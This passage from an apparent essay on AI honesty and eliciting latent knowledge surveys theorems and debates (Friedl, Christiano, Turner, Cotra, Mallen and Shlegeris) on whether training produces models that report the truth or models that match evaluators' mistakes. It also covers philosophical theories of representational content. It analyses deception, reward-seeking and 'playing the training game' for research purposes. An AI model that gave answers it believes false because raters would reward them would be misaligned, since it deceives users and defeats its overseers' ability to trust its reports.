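Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if no other answer is more probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes honestly give a wrong decision. Developers can reward true answers when they know the truth, but they usually cannot reward honest ones because they cannot directly observe what the agent believes.

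Honest and truthful answers are the same for a very capable agent if it has enough evidence to settle the answer and an accurate enough model of the world, because its best guess is then always right. In that case, developers would seem to need only to reward true answers, but someone or something has to decide which answers are true.

### What the theorems say

Friedl and colleagues add a node *E* for the evaluator, which may be a person or an automatic process. The evaluator chooses the most probable answer given its own evidence. The agent's answer *D* earns a reward of 1 if it matches *E*, and 0 otherwise. An agent whose answers always match the evaluator's is an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator.

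The paper illustrates this with a model that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer correctly labels all the training examples, but the model later has to judge code with flaws too subtle for her to detect.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example that works | correct | correct | correct |
| Training example with a visible bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
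| Later example with a subtle flaw | correct | incorrect | correct |

Theorem 5.1 covers training in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the agent's evidence points to one answer as the most probable truth and to a different one as the most probable verdict:

most probable *Y*, given the evidence ≠ most probable *E*, given the evidence.

Matching the verdict earns more reward, so an agent that maximises its training reward must give the answer it considers false. The theorem's conclusion is that every such agent is dishonest. Predictable errors by the raters were enough for the earlier calculation, but they are not enough for the theorem. Suppose a model can recognise a group of 100 conversations in which a harmed user warmly thanks the chatbot, and the raters mark 70 of them "unharmed". Answering "unharmed" every time earns 70 points and answering "harmed"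 earns 30, so the best policy is dishonest. If the raters mark only 40 of them "unharmed", the honest answer earns more and the theorem doesn't apply. In both cases, a learner that outputs probabilities, like the one in the calculation, would gain from modelling the raters' errors.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. The proof compares two goals that an agent might have:

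goal 1: give the most probable value of *Y*

goal 2: give the same answer as *E*.

The two goals require the same answers in every training situation, so an agent that perfectly pursues goal 2 everywhere also gets the highest possible reward throughout training. But in some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and there the agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one. If the training method could produce any agent that does perfectly in training, it could produce this one, so perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty. It could also produce an honest agent, since an agent with goal 1 does perfectly in training too. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either result is.

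The paper's title overstates its theorem. Training may well produce an honest agent, but the developers cannot be certain of that from the feedback alone.

### What the theorems assume and leave open

Some of the assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This removes the problem of the missing diamond, which imitative generalisation could not solve. The evaluator also reasons with a correct model of the world, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call too optimistic. Theorem 5.2 therefore needs only an evaluator that sometimes lacks the evidence to get the answer right, not confused concepts or careless raters.

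Other assumptions limit where the result applies. The agent makes a single decision, about the value of a variable, and Theorem 5.1 requires that its answer not change anything else the reward depends on. A model that classifies finished transcripts meets this condition, but a chatbot doesn't if its advice affects what the user does and what the raters then read. Friedl and colleagues also consider agents that perform perfectly across a range of conditions, which no real system does, so a real model might fail to learn the raters' mistakes even when they are learnable.

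The most important assumption in Theorem 5.2 is that the training method is indifferent between equally capable agents, by which Friedl and colleagues mean that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of them. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator is always among the candidates, however good the feedback was. In their abstract, they refer more broadly to any training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but such a strategy need not be indifferent. Gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others. If someone showed that it reliably finds the honest agent first, the theorem would no longer apply, even with the same labels.

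The theorem also allows for feedback based on a model's internals. The reward in the formal model can depend only on what the developers observe, and they normally cannot observe beliefs. If interpretability tools made beliefs observable, training could reward an agent for reporting them. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. It would require a way of reading beliefs that does not depend on the evaluator's judgments, so a probe fitted to raters' ratings would not work.

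### Why consider the worst case?

One could reasonably object that all this concerns what could happen, while developers need to know what probably will. In the 2021 game, a single conceivable failure defeats a proposal, however unlikely that failure is. A method that produced a direct translator 95 times out of 100 would therefore count as a failure, though most developers would be glad to have it. It seems more natural to judge proposals by how much they reduce the risk.

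Christiano and colleagues count a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and there is good reason to think it has the information to do better. They exclude borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms someone has replaced one by one over many years. They don't claim that the remaining failures are likely. They say that simple training on easy questions may work, and they report that Christiano would put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

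They aim so high mainly because a method might work for today's systems and then stop working with little warning. Any method that relies on people being able to see through an AI system's plans will fail at some point as the system improves. They also find worst cases convenient to work with, because researchers can reject a bad idea on paper much faster than they can run an experiment.

These reasons are a stronger case for doing the research than for pessimism about any particular model. For a chatbot that gives advice about common medicines, labels from pharmacists and follow-up calls would cover most of the ways a user can be harmed. A model that had learned "a careful pharmacist with the follow-up record would judge the user unharmed" would rarely mislead anyone. Each improvement to the evaluator leaves fewer situations in which A and S differ, and in many applications that may be enough.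 The remaining cases matter more for systems that know much more than their evaluators, or that search for plans with good ratings, since the search can lead them to the cases in which the evaluator is wrong.

The objection also assumes that developers can find out how likely the failure is. They can't learn this from a record of good results if the same evaluators graded those results, because a human simulator would have earned the same grades. To estimate the likelihood, researchers need tasks where they know the answer and can hide it from the graders.

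## When the data cannot decide, which concept does training favour?

Many settings of a network's numbers can fit the same labels equally well, but training ends at only one of them. The training method partly determines which one it tends to reach, a tendency called inductive bias. If training reliably favoured S, Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback would not apply. Some researchers have tried to create such a bias by adding penalties to the training, and others have argued about the bias that ordinary training has.

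### Simplicity and speed

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would fall more heavily on a human simulator than on a direct translator. Training would then minimise

loss on the questions + λ · penalty,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Since the two reporters tie on the easy questions, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator contains a model of how a person thinks, a procedure for reasoning with it and a way to read the predicted video out of the predictor, whereas the translator needs only a rule for locating each human concept in the predictor. Developers could widen this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need very few rules, but the simulator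 would still need the model of the person.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the translator's rules can keep getting longer. To count the people in a room, a reporter might need only a short rule if the predictor represents solid objects. If the predictor represents molecules, the rule has to specify which collections of molecules are people, and it is longer still if the predictor represents atoms or fields. Eventually the translation is more complex than the whole human model. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this example realistic, but they think translation could already be complicated for existing networks.

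How soon this happens presumably depends on the model's training data. A chatbot that learned about strokes from human writing may represent them much as doctors do, so a short rule could find S. Finding S in a model trained on raw heart-monitor signals might take a far longer rule.

A penalty on computing time is more likely to favour the translator. The simulator has to work through its model of a person to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The translator does slow down as the predictor grows, since it might have to do a little work on every node of a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. But a larger predictor has also done more reasoning that the translator can reuse.

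This helps only if the training questions are hard for the simulator. If a person could easily work out the answers from the video, simulation takes a modest, fixed amount of computation, and translation is again slower when the predictor is large enough. Harder questions don't always help. The simulator could not answer questions about an encrypted message, but neither could the translator if the predictor could not decode it. Developers would need questions that the predictor has solved and that take a person a great deal of reasoning. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset and left it as a direction for research.

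### When a verdict comes before the outcome

The predictor first works out what happens, then produces the video that shows it. A human simulator needs the finished video, whereas a direct translator can read the diamond's location from earlier activations. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the activations it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation. Otherwise it could avoid the penalty by starting from the inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

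Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will tear on camera.

Sometimes, however, it is possible to be certain what a person will believe before it is possible to be certain what is true. Another robber first alters the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and he will go through with the theft only if nobody can find out. The owner is then certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the robber may still not steal it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours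 it, and the reporter will then miss this theft.

Medical advice often has the same order of events. The raters judge the case of the man with the blood-pressure tablets from a transcript that is complete a month before his stroke. A penalty on late variables could favour A in such conversations if the model works through events in order.

### Reporters that fit one predictor, and answers that fit together

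A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find the diamond, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would mean nothing in a different network. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that stores videos in the same form. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

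A simulator can avoid this penalty by first checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it doesn't, so that it works with only one predictor, like the translator. The check requires it to store a description of that predictor. For a complicated predictor this takes a lot of memory, which a penalty on complexity would count against the simulator. But some huge predictors, such as a physics simulation in which countless atoms obey a few laws, have short descriptions. For these, the check could be simple and fast even if translation were complex and slow. Christiano and colleagues still saw promise in the idea, because a predictor is typically much more complex than its reporter.

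The last proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across inputs. Two videos might show nearly the same actions, with tampering visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that video, it may be reporting what people can see. A simulator that treats each video separately does nothing to fit its answers together. Doing so would take extra work, which might make translation the easier option.

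The counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers will pass the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent set of answers always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. The computation needed to find such a set depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor, finding it could again take less computation than translating. They say this argument is far from conclusive. By the end of their report, they were no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental obstacle rather than many technical ones.

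Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, tried to make translation useful to the predictor. In his *ELK Proposal* (2022), the predictor has to hand part of its reasoning to a simulated human. An encoder turns the predictor's state into beliefs for the human, the human thinks for a while, and a decoder passes the results back. Accurate beliefs should let the human contribute more to the prediction. Evan Hubinger pointed out that the encoder could instead supply footage from imaginary extra cameras. This footage would inform the human well enough in training, but a thief might later use a method that would fool even someone watching the extra cameras. The encoder would have learned an appearance concept for an observer with better evidence. Turner estimated a 90 percent chance that no simple design avoids every counterexample.

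### Strengthening the concept that is already active

Later in 2022, Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* made a more optimistic argument about the order in which a network learns things. He imagines training a robot to value diamonds, which are easier to define than human welfare. The network first learns to predict images and text, and then to imitate people, including some who walk towards diamonds. It therefore has a concept of a diamond before developers start rewarding it for approaching diamonds.

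Each update makes the rewarded actions more likely, and Turner expects this to happen through concepts that are active at the time. When the robot stands in front of a diamond, "diamond nearby" is strongly active, and a small change to the network can connect that concept to the robot's existing ability to approach things. Turner calls a learned influence on decisions, such as this connection, a shard. The developers also penalise the robot for approaching other objects, so that it doesn't learn to approach gems or shiny things in general. The first four rows below follow Turner's examples, and the last is a separating case.

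| Object in front of the robot | Is a diamond | Looks like a diamond to the trainer | Reward for approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | yes | yes | positive |
| Sapphire | no | no | negative |
| Five chairs | no | no | negative |
| Shiny white object that is plainly something else | no | no | negative |
| Fake that fools the trainer | no | yes | positive |

Turner argues that at this early stage the robot knows nothing about its training, so it cannot base its decisions on how the trainer will judge them. It may learn about the trainer later, but by then approaching diamonds already earns the reward, so a new concept would improve little. The tasks become harder, but each ends at a diamond, so the rewards keep strengthening the same concept. If this is right, translation might not become much harder as a model grows, because the old concept stays in use.

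Turner's argument has four empirical premises. The network must have a concept of a diamond close to the human one. That concept must be active when the reward arrives. The update must connect behaviour to it more strongly than to the other active concepts. And what the network learns early must survive later training. Turner treats the formation of the concept and the shard as open questions that researchers could study in existing models with interpretability tools.

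In this account, a few accidental rewards would not matter much, because they would only slightly strengthen various irrelevant habits. Turner expects the value placed on diamonds to weaken gradually as mistakes become more common. But rewarding the fake in the last row is a different kind of mistake, because "looks like a diamond" is active every time the fake fools the trainer and earns a reward.

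The chatbot's situation is less favourable than the robot's. The robot can see the diamond when it receives its reward, but a transcript usually ends before anyone knows how the user will fare, so "this user sounds well" may be the most active concept when the chatbot is rewarded. In Turner's story, the wish for human approval stays weak because approval rarely causes the reward, whereas approval causes all of the reward for a chatbot trained on ratings.

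Turner cites *Let's Agree to Agree* as evidence about learning order. The paper compared neural networks on common image benchmarks and one text benchmark. Networks with different designs learned the examples in a similar order, and stronger networks first learned the same examples as weaker ones, then learned more. Small models might therefore show what larger ones will learn first. However, the pattern disappeared on some artificial datasets, and the order in which a network learns examples doesn't show which of two concepts it uses to classify them. Turner also finds weak to moderate support in videos from research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

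A comment on Turner's post questions whether what a network learns first has a lasting effect. Each update changes the numbers in a very large network only slightly, so training may come close to weighing all the hypotheses that fit the data. Early learning would then matter less as networks grow, unless the larger amounts of training data offset this effect. Researchers could test this by training networks of several sizes on the same examples in different orders.

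### Glitter, diamonds and reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied with *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that a robot trained only to approach diamonds would never become very intelligent. Tasks that require thought would also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The robot's interest in diamonds might consist of several interests, in glittering things, in stones with a particular cut, or in being close to diamonds regardless of how many exist.

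In the comments, Turner asked why these interests should replace an interest in diamonds instead of accompanying it. He agreed that the intended shard might fail to form and called this one of the main ways his plan could go wrong, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training might help. An agent with both concepts would still have to choose between them when shown a convincing fake diamond. The debate about S and A is therefore partly about which is stronger, and a test that only detected S would not settle it.

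Soares's other objection concerns a later stage, when an intelligent agent starts to examine its own motives and resolve conflicts between them. The strongest motive need not win. Someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and decide on reflection that the unease was right. Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject any change to itself that led to fewer diamonds. His reply holds only if the agent still decides mainly that way when it begins to reflect.

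Researchers can study in present systems whether hard tasks create competing goals, but it is harder to study in advance how a more capable agent would revise its motives. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023) makes the more practical criticism that plans like Turner's depend on choices about the curriculum and rewards that nobody yet knows how to make.

### Data that is good enough but not too good

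The researcher John Wentworth took a middle position in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He started from natural abstractions, concepts that summarise the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The concept "tree", for example, captures much of how a tree affects distant things and leaves out the exact positions of its molecules, which have no effect at that distance. Such summaries are useful to a system with limited computing power, and networks trained to make predictions do often have a simple feature for trees. Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of these systems would also have a simple representation of human values.

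Data about what people want is only a stand-in for their values. But a system that already represents those values can use them as a shortcut to predicting the data. For this to work, the data has to be good enough for the shortcut to succeed, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced it. Wentworth doubted that such data necessarily exists. He put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20 percent if human values have a simple representation, and at about 10 percent overall.

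The earlier log-loss calculation gives a rough idea of the window's size. With fifty predictable errors in 10,000 labels, a learner that predicted the facts had a total log loss 454 bits higher than one that predicted the raters. Suppose training chose the explanation that took the fewest bits in total, counting both the concept and the labels it failed to predict. It would choose S only if describing the raters' verdicts took at least 454 bits more than describing the fact. In a standard text encoding, 454 bits hold about 56 characters, which is enough to add "mark users who thank the model warmly as unharmed".

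At the same error rate, the threshold would fall to 45 bits with 1,000 conversations and rise to about 45,000 with a million. Collecting more labels from the same raters therefore makes training more likely to favour A. With no errors, the threshold is zero and training favours the simpler concept. Gradient descent doesn't count bits, so these numbers illustrate how the threshold changes but don't predict what a real network will learn.

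Wentworth's argument doesn't establish that S is the simpler concept. People's opinions also have effects at a distance, and a network that predicts human writing has to represent them. His argument depends on empirical claims about both concepts and on the assumption that developers would discard training methods that turned out badly. He worried about this assumption, because developers who keep whichever AI seems to work well are also selecting for appearances.

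### Playing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the SmartVault report with Christiano and Xu, argues in detail for expecting A. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback. She makes three simplifying assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training eventually produces a model that can do scientific research by itself, and developers take only basic safety measures. She adopts the assumptions about racing and safety as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions.

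Cotra argues that a model this capable would know that it is being trained, who judges its work and what those judges tend to miss. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so deception would sometimes get more reward than honesty. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for instance, Alex would have done better to keep quiet about the Earth's motion around the Sun. Training reinforces strategies that get more reward, so Alex would learn to do whatever looks best to its judges, which Cotra calls playing the training game.

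More careful judges would change which behaviour looks best, but Alex could still try to work out what convinces them. According to Cotra, honesty can at best earn as much reward as deception, and only if training includes no situation in which Alex could recognise that deception would earn more. She thinks it is risky to hope that deep learning powerful enough to transform science will fail to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward.

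This argument is strong where the model can predict the judges' mistakes, but the pressure it relies on disappears when the labels are perfect. Cotra still considered the training game more likely in that case, though she did not defend this view in her main argument.

Much of Cotra's disagreement with Turner concerns timing. Turner expects the model to acquire its values before it understands its training. Cotra expects training to keep reinforcing any strategy that earns more reward, whatever the model learned first. Both views rest on empirical claims about when a model begins to understand its judges and how strongly early habits resist later rewards. In 2022 Cotra judged that GPT-3 had only superficial and inconsistent knowledge of its own situation, so much of her argument was a forecast. Researchers have since measured reward-seeking directly in OpenAI's o3.

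### Many motives, one training record

A model need not base its behaviour on either S or A. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), compare training to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. As a rough analogy,

probability of a motive after training ∝ its prior probability × how strongly training selects for it.

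The prior includes everything apart from the rewards, such as simplicity, speed and what the model learned from human text.

The main example is an AI that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. It could earn the most reward possible by seeking reward for its own sake, by seeking it as a means to some other goal, or by having narrower motives that together produce the same behaviour. A medical chatbot might similarly be polite, recommend a doctor whenever someone mentions chest pain, and reassure people who say they feel well. These habits could earn excellent ratings without any of them depending on the user's health or the rater's opinion.

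Different parts of the prior favour different motives. Seeking reward is a simple goal that applies to every task, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that it requires no reasoning about how reward serves some further goal. Narrow habits are faster because they apply without any such reasoning. The motive developers intended may have an advantage if descriptions of it and examples of people acting on it made it prominent before reward training began.

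If the rewards contain mistakes, a model with the intended motive earns less than the maximum reward, but training could still produce that motive. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them during training. Cotra's argument depends on the model finding such tricks. Mallen later acknowledged, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that the behavioral selection model leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motives, which was one of Soares's main concerns.

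The variety of training tasks may also affect which concept training favours. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits can be enough to earn them. Those habits may not apply to an unfamiliar task, but a general motive to work out what earns reward still does. *Physics of RL* expresses this idea in a simple mathematical model. Varied training can favour general patterns such as reward-seeking if what the model learns in one task carries over to others, which has to be tested. Every task has a grader, but a user's health matters in only some of them. A chatbot trained only on medical conversations may therefore be less likely to develop a general concept of what graders like than one trained on thousands of different tasks.

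## What makes a representation be about the fact rather than the appearance?

The debate about what training favours assumes that a feature can mean "the user is unharmed" rather than "the user looks unharmed". Philosophers use "content" for what a representation is about, and they disagree about what determines it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises this question for AI models by asking what makes a direction in activation space represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The main theories can disagree about whether the chatbot's "unharmed" feature represents the fact or the appearance. Some base content on what activates the feature, and others on what its activity leads to and whether those effects earned rewards.

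### The distality problem

A cow reflects light into someone's eye, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off activity in the brain. Philosophers use the term "distality problem" for the problem of explaining why this activity is about the cow rather than the image, when the image causes it just as reliably. The cow is a distal cause, meaning that it lies far back in the causal chain, and the image is a proximal cause, which lies near the end.

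In the chatbot, a user's condition affects what he types, and the text activates the feature. The rater's verdict is not part of this chain, because she reads the conversation afterwards. But the text already has the property that she would judge the user unharmed on reading it. A therefore concerns the text, at the near end of the chain, and S concerns the user's condition, at the far end. The man with the blood-pressure tablets complicates this, because his stroke happens a month after the conversation and so cannot cause anything in the model that reads it. A theory based on causes has to treat the feature as responding to the danger he is already in.

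A theory of content also has to allow for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief were about whatever causes it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", so it would be true. By the same rule, a feature that is active for the man with the tablets would mean "unharmed, or harmed but cheerful" and could never be wrong.

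### Information

Fred Dretske started from the notion of indication. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if *C* holds and, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

Because a state can't indicate something that isn't true, Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can fail at its function, which leaves room for error. But Dretske saw a problem with certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets align with magnetic north and so steer them down into oxygen-free mud, where they can survive. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them up to their deaths. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, and both descriptions fit the bacteria equally well.

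Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates Dretske's solution with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Both lead to the same internal state, so the state is not about the snake's look alone or its sound alone. It could still be about "snake look or snake sound". But if the rat can learn new signs, such as a smell, no fixed list covers them all, and what they have in common is the snake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether learning solves the problem, and that requiring learning seems to exclude innate perception.

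The chatbot's feature might similarly respond to a grateful message, a normal blood test or a report from a relative, and it might come to respond to a new sign that a user explains during the conversation. Dretske's argument would then rule out "the user says thank you" as the feature's meaning, but it would not rule out A. Raters can learn new signs too, so "these raters would judge him unharmed" covers as open-ended a range of evidence as "he is unharmed" does. Dretske had to choose only between a snake and a jumble of sensations, whereas the chatbot's signs all indicate both that he is unharmed and that the raters would judge him unharmed.

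### Constancy

According to Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar sets out Neander's test for which property a system responds to. An object causes a response because it is *D*, not because it is *Q*, if the response would have occurred with *D* alone but not with *Q* alone. Some cells in a toad's brain fire when a worm crawls past. They also fire when a worm-shaped strip of cardboard moves lengthwise, but not for food that lacks this shape and motion. Neander concludes that the cells represent something small, elongated and moving along its length.

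If *D* is "unharmed" and *Q* is "looks unharmed", the test cases are the playwright and the man with the tablets. A feature that is active for the playwright but not for the man responds to S. The test does not solve the distality problem, however, because the toad's cells also respond to patterns on its retina, and evolution favoured them for that too.

In 2018 Peter Schulte tried to solve this with perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable property while the sensory input changes. The toad's cells respond to an object one centimetre tall whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32. No single image is present every time the cells respond, so the object seems to be the only constant cause.

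Balthazar raises two difficulties. First, if the toad's ancestors had always met worms under the same conditions, one retinal pattern would have been present every time, and the capacity for constancy would have played no part in their success. The same problem arises for a chatbot trained only on harmed users who complain in much the same words. Second, constancy itself often depends on a pattern in the input. Suppose a white surface and a grey one reflect 6 and 3 units of light, and then 3 and 1.5 when the lamp dims. A simple visual system can recognise the white surface both times by treating the brightest region as white. "Brightest region" is a property of the incoming light, and it is present every time the system gets the answer right. If the grey surface later receives three times as much light as the white one, the grey reflects 4.5 units and the white 3, and the system mistakes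 grey for white.

"Would convince the raters" could play the same role for the chatbot. It is a complicated property of the text, and every correct response has it where the raters are right. Schulte breaks the tie by preferring the most natural cause, meaning the one least like a list of alternatives. Garson calls this ad hoc, and *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte, 2022) defends the solution against him. Naturalness may favour a snake over a list of sensations, but it is less clear that it favours S over A. Harm from medical advice includes strokes, overdoses and missed diagnoses, and it is hard to say whether these have more in common than the texts that satisfy a particular group of raters.

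### Which cause depends on the other

Jerry Fodor hoped to explain meaning without appealing to functions. On his theory of asymmetric dependence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* defines it, a symbol means *X* if it is a law that *X*s cause the symbol, and if anything else that causes it does so only because *X*s do. The dependence must not run the other way, and it must hold at a single time, so the order in which someone learned the connections doesn't matter. For example, foxes sometimes trigger the thought "dog" because people mistake them for dogs. Foxes would stop triggering it if dogs did, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes stopped.

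The chatbot's feature therefore means S if reassuring appearances activate it only because the user's being unharmed activates it. Suppose the model predicts what a drug will do to the user, and treats a rater's likely approval as further evidence that the advice is safe. Its response to approval then depends on its response to safety, so the feature means S. If the model instead predicts what raters will think, and uses pharmacology only because some raters know pharmacology, the feature means A.

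The main objection is that everything reaches the model as text. Suppose dogs trigger a symbol only through one characteristic look. If dogs came to look different, the old look would still trigger the symbol but dogs would not. If the look stopped triggering it, dogs would stop triggering it too. The symbol would then mean the look. Fodor's reply, quoted in Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, is that someone with enough background knowledge can recognise a cow from almost any sight, sound or smell. The proximal causes form an endless list, which cannot be the meaning of a simple concept. *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes his reasoning. Even if he is right about cows, his reply has the same gap as Dretske's, since A is no more a list than S is.

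Boghossian also objects to causal theories in general. He imagines a substance, ABC, that people could distinguish from water only inside a black hole, where nobody could survive to do it. ABC could cause the thought "water" in any way that water can, so a causal theory implies that the word means "water or ABC". Intuitively, it means only water. Fodor replied that a substance must actually have caused the thought to be part of its meaning, which excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto. Boghossian then supposes that our lakes contain traces of ABC. The word still seems to mean only water, just as "gold" does not include the fool's gold mixed into the first samples.

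Some harms might leave no trace in any evidence the model could ever receive. A doctor's concept of harm covers them, since she can think that a patient has suffered damage nobody will detect. If Boghossian is right, a purely causal theory could not attribute quite the same concept to a model.

### Success

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look at what a representation leads to. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, considers a system that responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*, whose biological purpose is an end *E*. The state then represents

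C = the condition that ensures that *B* achieves *E*.

Vervet monkeys have an alarm call that makes other monkeys look up. Looking up helps when there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. An advantage of this theory is that *C* doesn't have to cause *R*, which makes it easier to explain representations of the future.

Several authors have extended the idea from natural selection to machine learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) traces the function of a network's weights to their role in reducing the loss during training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who includes learning from feedback among the processes that determine what counts as success.

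For the chatbot, let *R* be the "unharmed" feature, *B* a reassuring reply and *E* a high reward. A reassuring reply gets a high reward when the raters would approve of it, so on this reading the feature means A.

A comparison with rabbits shows how strong this argument is. Suppose rabbits evolve an alarm state that makes them freeze when a dog is near. Fodor asked why the state should mean "dog" instead of "something that looks like a dog", since responding to either would have saved the rabbits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that dogs, unlike mere look-alikes, eat rabbits. For the chatbot, the same reply favours the appearance, because the man with the tablets earned it as much reward as a user who stayed well.

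Papineau's notion of a specific function might explain how the representation could be about S after all. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps deliver oxygen, but it has not malfunctioned if the lungs fail. In the same way, the state that makes a frog snap its tongue represents a flying insect, not a source of nutrients or a means to reproduction, because the prey-catching system has performed its function once it catches the insect. Perhaps the part of the chatbot that writes advice has the specific function of keeping users well, and approval is a later effect.

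But a frog has to catch the insect to feed itself, whereas the user's health next month plays no part in producing today's rating. Specific functions would favour S more clearly if the reward depended on what later happened to the user. Even then, the training algorithm would need some record or measurement of the outcome. Papineau also allows motivational states to have ends of their own. A desire for water aims at water, and a state that guides the animal's pursuit of it represents where the water is, even if drinking does the animal no good. If the chatbot had a goal of keeping users well, a feature that guided its pursuit of this goal could mean S. We would then have to explain what makes the goal about health rather than approval.

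The history before reward training matters too. The feature may have helped the model predict medical case reports when it matched the patients' actual condition. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a trait's function, so a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. On this view, reward training could change the feature's meaning from S to A without changing when it is active.

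Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is an objection to the whole approach. The kimu are simple colour-blind creatures. A mutation makes some of them sensitive to red and attracted to it, so they climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley. Papineau's theory implies that their new state means something like "no snorf here", though their eyes detect only redness. Papineau accepts this if the state does nothing except get them up the hill. If it also helped them to find apples and avoid blood, it would mean "red", because only redness would explain success at all three tasks. Similarly, there is less reason to think a feature means S if the chatbot uses it only to choose pleasing replies than if the chatbot also uses it to predict the user's next blood test and write a summary for his doctor.

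### The same network with two histories

The two approaches differ most clearly when the training labels are perfect. The table compares networks rewarded by raters with networks whose rewards depended directly on users' health. The raters made no mistakes in training, so both sources gave the same rewards. The rows differ in how the feature responds, after training, to someone like the man with the tablets.

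| | Raters' verdicts determined the rewards | Users' health determined the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **The feature is inactive when a user is in danger but looks well** | Fodor: S. Papineau, with reward as the end: A. | Both: S. |
| **The feature is active when a user is in danger but looks well** | Both: A. | Fodor: A. Papineau, with reward as the end: S. |

The two networks in a row received the same rewards, so they could have exactly the same weights, but Papineau's theory would still give their features different contents. Davidson's Swampman is a similar case. He is physically identical to an ordinary person but came into existence by chance and has no past, so theories based on selection seem to deny that he has thoughts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents Shea's theory as a useful response because it relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. Someone who thinks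 content depends on history can also accept that physically identical things can have different contents, just as two identical photographs can show different twins, depending on who stood in front of the camera.

Knowing the history of two identical networks might help a developer decide whether either has made a mistake, though it would not help her predict what they will do, since they will do the same thing. In the lower right-hand cell, Papineau's theory implies that the feature is wrong about the man's health, while Fodor's implies that it correctly represents that he looks well. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan cannot easily allow for a state that is wrong in the same way every time. Our experiences of colour might be like this, if objects are not coloured. A model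 could likewise be consistently wrong about which users are safe, and a theory that identifies meaning with whatever a feature tracks would tend to describe it as right about something else.

### What an interpreter could find out

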